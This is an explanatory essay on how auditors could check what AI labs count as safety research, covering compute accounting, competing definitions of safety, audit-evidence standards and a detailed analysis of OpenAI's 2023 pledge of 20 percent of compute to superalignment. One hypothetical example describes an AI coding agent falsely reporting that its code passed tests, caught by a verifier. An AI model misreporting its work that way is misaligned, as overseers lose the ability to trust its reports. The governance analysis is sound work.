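# How an auditor could verify what an AI lab counts as safety research

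## What a safety label claims and what checking it requires

A safety label is an AI lab's statement that a person, project, paper or block of computing power belongs to safety research. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models, and most of their technical work is capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more able, whatever else it does. Outsiders want to know how much effort goes to safety and how much to capabilities, partly because resources are one of the few aspects of a safety effort that anyone can count. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists a safety team's headcount, computing power and data budget among the factors that affect how safely an organisation runs its systems.

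The records needed to check a safety label are mostly confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine such material under confidentiality agreements and publish their conclusions. The auditors would see a lab's decision logs, meeting notes and accounts of its computing power, and would interview its staff.

### Compute and how a lab divides it

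The unit used here for compute, or computing power, is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common standard, often Nvidia's H100 chip, before adding them up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, or roughly 42 million GPU-hours a day.

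A lab uses its compute for inference and for research and development (R&D). Inference means running finished models, mostly to answer customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, and that R&D's share was larger the year before.

Most R&D compute goes to work that isn't tied to a named product, and outsiders have little evidence for deciding which of that work was safety research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and other R&D. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending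 when they listed their shares. Final runs accounted for about 23 percent of that spending at MiniMax and about 12 percent at Z.ai.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a fuller breakdown of a lab's compute. Capabilities R&D takes 64 percent, serving customers takes 19 percent, and another 2 percent serves customers but also feeds back into training. Classifiers that screen for misuse take 4 percent, R&D with minimal effect on capabilities takes another 4 percent, and the remaining 7 percent is idle.

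### Four claims in one percentage

To check the claim "We spend X percent on safety", an auditor has to establish four things: what the lab counted, out of what base, over what period, and by what definition of safety. In Dean and Larsen's example, the same lab can report figures from 4 to 11 percent without changing anything it does. Counting all non-capabilities R&D as safety research, which is generous, gives 4 percent of all compute or 6 percent of R&D compute. Adding the misuse classifiers gives 8 percent of all compute, or 11 percent of the compute used for R&D and the classifiers together.

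A lab may count dollars, GPU-hours or chips set aside, and safety's share can differ depending on which it counts. Denain and Wu caution that spending differs from computation performed, because experiments lose more chip time than final training runs do to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If a lab's safety work consists largely of small experiments, safety will probably have a larger share of spending than of computation. Chips set aside for a safety team may also go unused.

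The base raises a similar problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of the compute they use. Secured compute, the base of OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent, is a third measure that covers chips a lab owns or has contracted for, even if they are not yet running.

The period a claim covers matters more in this industry than in most because the totals grow so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. If a lab growing at that rate had assigned a tenth of its compute to safety at the start and kept the same chips there, safety's share would have fallen to about 0.6 percent by the end. The lab could still truthfully say that it had never taken a chip away from safety.

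### Three definitions of safety work

The remaining claim, the definition, is the hardest to pin down. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that no consensus has emerged on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. Three approaches are in use.

One way to define safety research is by topic. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) list research areas including verification, the monitoring of AI systems and research on the resilience of society. Hendrycks and Mazeika have a shorter list: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. With such a list, an auditor can easily classify most projects from a title and a summary. But work on a safety topic may mainly produce more capable models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They took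 models' scores on ordinary tests of ability, extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, and gave each model a capabilities score on it. Then they checked whether models that ranked high on that score also ranked high on safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench, a common test of alignment with human preferences, the correlation across chat models was 79 percent. Ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 68 percent on average. A lab could therefore improve its "alignment" result just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when capability gains of this kind pass for safety progress.

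Another approach defines safety research by its intent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Their definition is deliberately broad and includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, which many safety researchers treat as marginal. A lab that adopted it could therefore report a larger share of its work as safety research without starting anything new. Intent is practical for an auditor to use because researchers can record it before they know the results. But motives are often mixed, and two teams can run the same experiment for different reasons.

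Under the last approach, work counts as safety research if its effect is to help safety more than it advances capabilities. Ren and colleagues call this differential safety progress, but their correlations apply to benchmarks and cannot be used to classify a single project. To assess single projects, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest measuring how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it improves general ability, such as accuracy on a standard image test. They say safety work should improve the balance between the two, and they advise more cautious researchers to keep the gain in general ability near zero. Dean and Larsen use a stricter rule. They count compute as capabilities compute if the work has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

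These definitions can conflict. Suppose a small lab spends 200,000 GPU-hours in one quarter on a verifier, a model that reads an AI coding agent's work and flags cases where the agent falsely reported that its code had passed its tests. The manager who approved the project wrote that customers were complaining and the company was losing sales. At first the verifier only alerts human reviewers. The share of false reports they miss falls from 30% to 10%, and the agent's programming score doesn't change. Two quarters later, another team uses the verifier's judgments to train the agent, and the agent's programming score rises from 50 to 65.

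| Definition | Verdict on the verifier | Records that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Safety: the subject is monitoring | Project titles, job titles, publications |
| Intent | Not safety: the stated aim was to keep customers | Charter, decision logs, meeting notes, interviews |
| Effect, at first | Safety: fewer missed false reports, no gain in ability | Test results from before and after |
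| Effect, two quarters later | Capabilities under Dean and Larsen's rule; open to dispute under a balance test | Compute log of the later jobs that used the verifier |

When a lab approves a project, it writes a charter that states the project's aim, owner, budget and expected use. The compute log records each job run on a cluster of chips. The balance test gives no result for the last row because 20 fewer missed reports and 15 points of programming score have no common unit, so somebody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. If the lab used 4 million GPU-hours for R&D that quarter, the choice of definition changes its safety share by five percentage points.

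### The auditor's basic questions

Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to trust a company's own records, and much of their practice applies here. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of listed companies. With some adaptation, its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, supports five questions that an auditor can ask about any record behind a safety label.

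An auditor can check whether the records behind a safety label exist. If a lab says it approved forty safety projects, there should be forty charters, and a job in the compute log for each project that used chips. The PCAOB tells auditors that questioning a company's staff does not, by itself, provide sufficient evidence, so interviews cannot replace missing records. They are still useful for finding out which documents to request.

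An auditor needs to check whether a record was made while the work was going on. In the invented case, the approval note counts against the label, but a manager could rewrite it a year later in terms of "preventing harm from agents that mislead their users", and the verifier would then easily pass Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test. A record made at the time is harder to fit to a later claim, provided the auditor can see the original and its edit history.

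The reliability of evidence depends partly on who controlled it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence that comes only from the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. It gives a company's internal data more weight when the company has effective controls over them. By these standards, an invoice from the firm that rents chips to the lab is good evidence. It can establish how many hours the lab bought, but usually not how the lab used them. That use is the most important part of the claim, and to check it the auditor usually has to rely on the lab's internal records.

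To verify the percentage of compute a lab uses for safety, an auditor has to check both the safety total and the overall total. A lab can raise the percentage by counting too much compute as safety or by leaving compute out of the overall total. PCAOB notes that the relevance of a test depends on whether its design can catch overstatement or understatement, and here an auditor needs both kinds. To catch an overstated safety total, the auditor starts from the list of safety projects and traces each one to the log. To catch an understated overall total, the auditor has to start from the chips and look for hours that appear in no category, because checking safety projects won't reveal a data centre missing from the accounts. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular audited reports on compute allocation, which would need the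 same two checks.

Present practice is also weakest on completeness. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, they expect that auditors will have to take claims about compute largely on trust, because tracking compute well is technically difficult. The second level involves several months of work, which they roughly price at $1 million or more, yet auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not deceiving them. For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones and protecting whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without good reason, they suggest that the auditor count the refusal against the company.

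An auditor can check whether an independent record agrees with the label. A project's charter may describe it as safety research while the compute log shows its output going straight into the training of the next product. The PCAOB requires an auditor who finds such a conflict to do the further work needed to resolve it and to consider what it implies for the rest of the audit. It also warns that more evidence of the same type does not make up for poor quality. Ten interviews with members of the same team give the auditor something closer to one independent source than ten.

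### Fixing the definition first

All five questions assume that the auditor knows what the records are supposed to prove. In assurance, the wider practice of checking claims that are not financial accounts, the benchmarks for measuring a subject are called criteria. The UK regulator's standard, FRC's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), defines a misstatement as a difference between the reported information and the proper measurement of the subject under the criteria. So if a lab has never said what it means by safety research, an auditor who finds the verifier in the safety total cannot call it a misstatement, because there are no criteria to measure it against.

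ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the example of customer satisfaction. One evaluator might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, another might count repeat purchases within three months, and the two could reach different results about the same company. ICAEW does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. Its test for regulations, which also applies here, is whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared. They could for "X percent on safety", as the range from 4 to 11 percent shows. A lighter audit would not solve the problem, because ICAEW says that criteria unsuitable for a thorough engagement are also unsuitable for a limited one.

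The lab has to define safety research before it adds up its figures. A lab that chooses a definition afterwards can try several and publish the most flattering result, and the auditor may still find that every record is genuine. Not everyone has to accept the definition. ICAEW allows criteria written for a single engagement, provided they are fit for the purpose and the report's readers can see them. For example, a lab might commit in advance to reporting the share of each quarter's R&D GPU-hours that went to projects whose charters named a harm to be reduced, excluding any job whose output later trained a released model. An auditor could test that figure even if critics thought the definition too narrow or too generous.

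## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and pledged a fifth of its secured compute to the problem the team would work on. Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team, and people familiar with its work told a reporter that the team had never received anything close to that amount. That summer, OpenAI told a group of US senators that it was keeping the pledge. Both accounts could be accurate, because the first described one team's compute and OpenAI said the pledge covered safety work across the company.

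### What OpenAI promised

The problem was superintelligence alignment, meaning how to make AI systems much smarter than humans do what humans intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, wrote that existing methods rely on people to judge a model's behaviour, and that people won't be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. They aimed to solve the problem within four years by building an automated researcher roughly as good at alignment work as a human, then running it with very large amounts of compute.

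OpenAI states the pledge twice in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, it says it is starting a new team and dedicating 20 percent of the compute it has secured to date "to this effort". Someone who read only that paragraph would reasonably conclude that the compute was for the new team. Further down, OpenAI gives the purpose as solving superintelligence alignment and commits a fifth of the compute "secured to date over the next four years". It calls the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expects many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up. Under this fuller version, other teams working on the problem could also use some of the compute.

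The purpose is the clearest part of the pledge. Near the end of the text, OpenAI separates the new team's work from its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, disinformation, bias and other harms. The total that the 20 percent is taken from is also fairly clear, since "to date" fixes it as of July 2023. Some readers took the pledge to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have over the next four years. The grammar just about allows that reading, but it makes the words "to date" redundant.

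OpenAI didn't say whether it was measuring compute in chips, dollars or GPU-hours. It also didn't say whether 20 percent was a level to maintain for four years or a fixed total to use by the end of that period. It didn't promise to publish how much compute it had used.

### What Leike said that month

Leike filled some of these gaps in two podcast interviews. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he said that the secured compute included purchase orders and that OpenAI had wanted a number large enough to show it was serious. He thought a much larger number could have made people doubt that OpenAI would still be able to train state-of-the-art models. He found it plausible that the 20 percent was more than all other investments in alignment combined.

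He said the effort might need much less than 20 percent or might have to ask for more, so he didn't treat the figure as a quota. His timetable also put the heaviest use late, because the automated researcher had to be built before it could be run in large numbers. He wanted to know within two years which techniques could align it, and to have mostly finished building it within three. Low compute use at first would have been consistent with this plan.

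About two weeks after the announcement, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested to Leike that the new team must have an extremely high amount of compute per person. Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, he said, his team might develop a method, and another team that was better at scaling might then use much of the compute on it.

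Wiblin also passed on a listener's worry that a fifth of the compute secured so far would look small once OpenAI had grown. Leike answered that the right comparison was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which the pledge would increase by much more than a factor of three. He was also fairly confident that his team would get more compute if it had a good plan for using it.

Leike also distinguished Superalignment from OpenAI's other alignment work. He told AXRP that his old alignment team had two groups. The practical alignment group worked on OpenAI's most capable current models. After ChatGPT became a large product, that work moved to other teams and grew to involve probably more than a hundred people. The scalable alignment group, which studied problems that only future models would pose, became Superalignment. It had about 20 people, and Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of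 the year. So in July 2023, most of the people at OpenAI who did alignment work in the broad sense were not working on the problem named in the pledge.

People were already shortening the pledge. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a post by Leike saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give over 20 percent of its computational resources to a project that Leike would oversee. Both versions omit "secured to date", and Wiblin's also suggests that Leike would control all of that compute.

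### Fortune's account

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI had never fulfilled its pledge. He relied on about six anonymous people familiar with the team's work.

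Kahn's sources said that OpenAI set a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter, and that the Superalignment team's share was always far below 20 percent. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra GPU capacity for new projects. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

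All the sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, which is the right base for the percentage. One added that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

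The small share is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it looks, because a team of 25 that was still developing its methods might have been unable to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Leike had told 80,000 Hours that his team had nothing it could simply run at scale. The refused requests are stronger evidence, since a team with more compute than it can use has little reason to keep asking for more. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

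The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman got his job back and Sutskever never returned to work. The sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. One person said instead that the team had been short of compute from the start. The loss of a powerful sponsor could explain much of the shortage if the five are right. But if the team was always short, OpenAI was withholding compute while the pledge was new and Sutskever, its chief scientist, was leading the team.

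Leike's public posts after his resignation fit the later date better. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He gave no percentage, but his posts are the best public evidence of a shortage because he was speaking on the record about a team he had led.

The anonymous accounts are harder to weigh. Kahn doesn't mention his sources showing him any budget or allocation record, and most of them may have worked on the same team. But they talked even though some feared for their jobs and others for their vested equity, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. An auditor who wanted to interview former staff about compute would first need OpenAI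 to release them from any such agreement in writing.

Even the date the team ended is uncertain. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said in May 2024 it had folded the superalignment researchers into its broader research arm. But The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported testimony from a former employee, Campbell, who said she learned at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team "would also be disbanded", along with the AGI Readiness team. She may have misremembered, or a smaller group may have kept the name. If a team did last until then, an auditor would need to count about seven more months of its allocations.

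### The report of 1 to 2 percent

Kahn's sources had said that the team got less than 20 percent, but not how much it got. In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation reported that the team received only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. The investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and hundreds of pages of other internal documents, but it's unclear from the summary whether the percentage came from a document or an interview.

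It also omits the total that the percentage is based on. OpenAI's compute was growing so fast that 1 or 2 percent of what it had secured in July 2023 is much less than 1 or 2 percent of what it was running the following spring.

If the team's hardware was old, as reported, the percentage could overstate the computing power it received. Suppose half of a lab's chips are new and half are old, and an old chip does a third of the work of a new one. A team that gets 2 percent of the chips, all of them old, has 1 percent of the lab's computing power. An auditor would need to know whether the New Yorker's figure refers to chips or to computing power. Old chips may also have too little memory for experiments on the largest models, and converting the chips into standard units of computing power would not reveal this.

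When the magazine asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, meaning preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." A confused press officer's reply is weak evidence of how OpenAI spends its research budget. But the pledge runs until July 2027, and the compute could not have been in use if nobody at OpenAI was working on the problem the pledge was meant to address.

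### The senators' question and OpenAI's reply

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on July 22, 2024. In the first of twelve questions, they asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety. They cited both the original announcement and the Fortune article but omitted the phrase "secured to date", the pledge's four-year period and its focus on superintelligence.

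OpenAI could easily answer the question without giving a number, because the senators asked what percentage of its compute it was actually setting aside only if it did not plan to honour the pledge. If it did plan to, they asked it to describe the steps it was taking. In their last question, they asked for documentation of how OpenAI planned to meet its voluntary commitments to the White House, but they requested no documents about compute.

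OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns* reported. He said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI was continuing to uphold it. The company gave no figure for what it had spent. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduced an August 1 post on X in which Altman made the same point less precisely.

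| Version | Who would use the compute | Purpose | Base | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | The new team, with many others contributing | Superintelligence alignment | Compute secured to date | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | Not stated | Research on AI safety | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated |
| OpenAI's reply to the senators | The whole company | AI safety | Computing resources it had secured | "Multi-year" |
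| Altman's post, August 2024 | The whole company | Safety efforts | "The computing resources" | Not stated |

OpenAI has a good case that the compute was not meant only for the Superalignment team. It wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, and within weeks Leike said that the compute was not necessarily for his team, long before anyone accused the company of breaking the pledge. The announcement's opening paragraph supports reading the whole 20 percent as the Superalignment team's budget, but the fuller version does not.

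OpenAI's case about the purpose is much weaker. In the 2023 text, it committed the compute to superintelligence alignment and described work on current models as something separate that it was already doing. In its reply to the senators, it described the purpose as AI safety in general. Suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI was already using 10 percent of its compute to reduce misuse and bias in ChatGPT. None of that would count under the original wording, but under the later wording this existing work would have put OpenAI halfway to its target on the day it made the pledge.

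The broader purpose would also cover work that nobody had in mind in 2023, such as monitoring. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new monitoring was adding about 20 percent to compute. The similarity to the pledge's figure is a coincidence. But if the overhead applied to everything a lab ran, monitoring would take 20 units for every 100 units of other work, or about 17 percent of the total. A lab could therefore come close to "20 percent for AI safety" without doing any research on superintelligence.

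The changes to the base are subtler. OpenAI's reply keeps the past tense of "had secured", so it is literally consistent with a base fixed in July 2023. But OpenAI didn't correct the senators, who had asked about 20 percent of its computing resources without specifying a date. Altman's post drops the qualification, and Digital Watch summarised the company's answer as a pledge of 20 percent of its computing resources. One of OpenAI's changes, the addition of "at least", made the promise stricter than the original.

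### The arithmetic of 20 percent

The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports that the electricity OpenAI's data centres can draw rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. The company's computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

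Suppose OpenAI's yearly compute capacity was 100 units at the time of the pledge and then tripled every year. Its capacity over the four years would be 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The table shows the share of each year's compute that OpenAI would have to provide under four readings of the pledge.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
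| Even: 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 5 percent a year: 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Back-loaded: 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Shortened wording: 20 percent of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The even reading is the most generous one that fits "secured to date", yet it comes to only 2 percent of all the compute OpenAI would have over the four years. If capacity quadrupled each year instead, the yearly shares would be 20, 5, 1.3 and 0.3 percent. The shortened wording, which the senators and Altman used, would require ten times as much compute as the even reading and forty times as much as the 5-percent reading. A member of the public who heard "20 percent of its computing resources" would probably have expected the 800 units.

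OpenAI's own capacity figures support the same conclusion. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, about 2 percent of the capacity OpenAI projected for 2025. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a January 2025 commitment to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. A fifth of that would be 2 gigawatts, fifty times the 0.04 gigawatts.

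Leike included purchase orders in the compute to which the 20 percent applied, which complicates the calculation. If OpenAI had 100 units running in July 2023 and orders that would bring it to 300 a year later, the pledge would amount to 60 units a year once the new chips arrived. That would still be 20 percent of OpenAI's compute in the second year, but if compute kept tripling, the share would fall to 6.7 percent in the third year and 2.2 percent in the fourth. Nobody outside the company knows how large the orders were.

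The size of the pledge also depends on the length of OpenAI's contracts. The company rents its computing capacity from cloud providers, as Epoch AI notes, so it had secured the use of certain chips for a certain time. If its contracts in July 2023 guaranteed 100 units a year for four years, it had secured 400 units, and a fifth of that is 80 units, the same as in the even reading. If they guaranteed only one year, a fifth is 20 units, which OpenAI could have spread evenly over the four years or saved for the end. The dispute between 20 percent a year and 5 percent a year may therefore depend partly on when some cloud contracts ended.

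Fortune's account and the report of 1 to 2 percent both cover the team's short life, roughly the first of the four years. They contradict the even reading if the team's compute is the right thing to count. If OpenAI's capacity tripled each year at a steady rate, it would have reached roughly 250 units by May 2024, and 20 units would still have been about 8 percent of that, well above the reported 1 to 2 percent.

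Under the 5-percent reading, it is less clear whether OpenAI kept its pledge. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023, the team received less than half of what it was due. If the figure is a share of everything OpenAI was running in May 2024, the team could have received its full 5 units, which would have been 2 percent of the total and within the reported range. Fortune's report is consistent with both cases, because 5 percent is also far from 20.

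Neither report contradicts the back-loaded reading, under which the team should have expected 1 or 2 percent in the first year. This reading also fits Leike's research plan, which called for heavy use of compute at the end. The refusals are harder to explain under this reading, because OpenAI could have granted the team's requests early and counted them against the total, and Leike had expected that a good plan would be enough to get more compute. The disbanding of the team is also hard to explain, because OpenAI would have needed researchers ready to use the final year's compute.

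If other teams' work counts, as OpenAI maintains, the published figures are consistent with all of these readings. Under the even reading, the Superalignment team would have used 1 or 2 units in the first year, and the rest of the company would have had to spend 18 or 19 on superintelligence alignment. OpenAI has never said which teams did this. Leike described the other alignment work as part of the ChatGPT product, which makes such spending unlikely, but nobody can rule it out without the other teams' allocations.

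The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still meet the pledge by leaving most of the compute until the end, and growth means this would take only a small share of its capacity. If it had spent nothing until the final year, 20 units would be 0.7 percent of that year's capacity and 80 units would be 3 percent. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety. Whether any of those resources count towards the pledge depends on what OpenAI used them for.

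### The documents that would settle it

An auditor could resolve most of this with a few internal records, starting with an inventory of the compute OpenAI had secured on July 5, 2023. It would list the chips then available by type, and every cloud contract and purchase order signed by that date, with quantities, delivery dates and end dates. From this the auditor could calculate the base in GPU-hours. The auditor could also check the inventory against the cloud providers' own copies of the contracts, which OpenAI doesn't control.

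The quarterly compute allocations would then show what OpenAI planned to give each team. There should be sixteen sets between July 2023 and July 2027, and the auditor would need the figures for every team, since the pledge allowed any team to contribute. After May 2024, team names would no longer be enough, because OpenAI had moved the Superalignment researchers elsewhere. The auditor would have to trace which projects they joined and whether those projects were still about superintelligence. Allocations show only what a team could have used, so the auditor would compare them with the compute logs.

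The flex requests and the answers to them would show how much compute the team requested but didn't get. Their dates would settle the disagreement among Kahn's sources about when the shortage began. Many refusals in August and September 2023 would support the person who said the shortage existed from the beginning, while refusals that began or multiplied after November would support the other five. The auditor should ask for every team's requests, because a high refusal rate means something different if product teams were refused just as often.

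The size of the team's requests also matters. If together they would have raised its share of OpenAI's compute from 2 percent to 4, the shortage was real, but the team wasn't yet trying to use anything close to a fifth. If the increase would have been to 15 percent, OpenAI's leaders were refusing compute the company had promised. Some of these exchanges may have taken place in meetings or chat messages, so the auditor could ask McGrew, Murati and the team's former leaders where to look.

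An auditor could test the claim about the oldest hardware against cluster assignments, the records of which groups of chips each team could use. With the chip types and dates, the auditor could convert the team's share into a common unit and work out whether the 1 to 2 percent referred to the number of chips or to computing power.

The last document, an internal definition of the pledge, may not exist. It could be a board paper, a budget memo or an email among the people who drafted the announcement. If someone at OpenAI wrote before July 5, 2023 that the 20 percent would cover all safety work across the company, Kwon's "always intended" is accurate, and the announcement described the purpose badly. If the earliest such statement dates from the summer of 2024, the company changed the definition after the complaints. If OpenAI never wrote a definition, an auditor couldn't certify that it had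 kept or broken the pledge. The auditor could still report how many GPU-hours went to superintelligence alignment in each quarter since July 2023, and anyone could compare those numbers with the four readings.

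## Job titles and staff time: lessons from research grant payrolls

Labs describe their safety effort in terms of staff as well as compute. They name safety teams, appoint heads of safety and advertise safety jobs, and outsiders count the people who seem to hold such roles. Team names, job titles and job ads are fairly reliable evidence of how a lab has organized its staff, but they show little about what anyone did at work. US universities face a similar problem when a government grant pays part of the salary of a professor who also teaches. The federal rule on charging salaries to grants requires records of the work itself, and an AI lab could keep similar records.

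### What titles and organisation charts record

A job title is evidence that a role exists and that the lab describes it as safety work. An organisation chart also shows who reports to whom, and a series of dated charts will usually show when the lab formed or dissolved a team. Job advertisements can supply dates too, and outsiders hold copies that the lab can't edit. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings by Anthropic and OpenAI. If a lab advertised a post as work on content filters in March and called it alignment research in December, such an archive would still have the March version. It wouldn't show whether the lab filled the post or what the new employee did.

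A dispute at OpenAI shows how little an organization chart can settle. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agree about the new arrangement. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI said that its research leaders for those subjects, and for AI self-improvement, all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

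Organization charts from June and August would probably confirm all of this, but the two sides could still disagree about whether several leaders who report to one boss make a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so a count of safety staff might not have changed. To find out whether OpenAI was doing less of this work, an auditor would need to know how the team's former members spent their time before and after the change.

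Team rosters can mislead in the other direction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asks them to list their technical safety teams. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI named seven subteams and projects. The list left out Preparedness, although the company had published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that April. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI named the same seven and added Preparedness. OpenAI probably didn't mean either list to be complete, since it said only that its subteams and projects "include" the ones it named, but someone comparing the two lists might conclude that the Preparedness team was new in 2026.

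### Published counts of safety staff

The Institute's survey also asks each company for its approximate number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical safety research. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one FTE. But the survey tells companies to count each person once, by primary team. A company that follows this instruction will report everyone on a safety team as doing safety research, whatever they work on, and nobody on other teams.

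Z.ai, a Chinese lab, was the only company to give a headcount in either edition of the survey. In December 2025 it reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, and preferred not to describe their missions. Post-training is the stage where developers turn a raw model into a usable product, and much of it is capabilities research. In July 2026 Z.ai reported "10+" people in a single Safety Center. Leaving out two teams could explain the whole drop, so the company may not have moved anyone off safety work. It described the center's work as immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get round a model's restrictions. In the survey, this is distinct from forward-looking research, on which Z.ai reported no staff.

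OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams in 2026 but gave no staff numbers, so the available counts for most of the leading labs come from outsiders or former employees.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated to Fortune that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, had fallen from about 30 to about 16 during 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names eight people who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike, so outsiders can check much of the decline against public resignations, but the 16 who remained are harder to check. Kokotajlo also said that some members of the dissolved Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. He knew these people and could count them, but someone working from a roster would probably have missed them.

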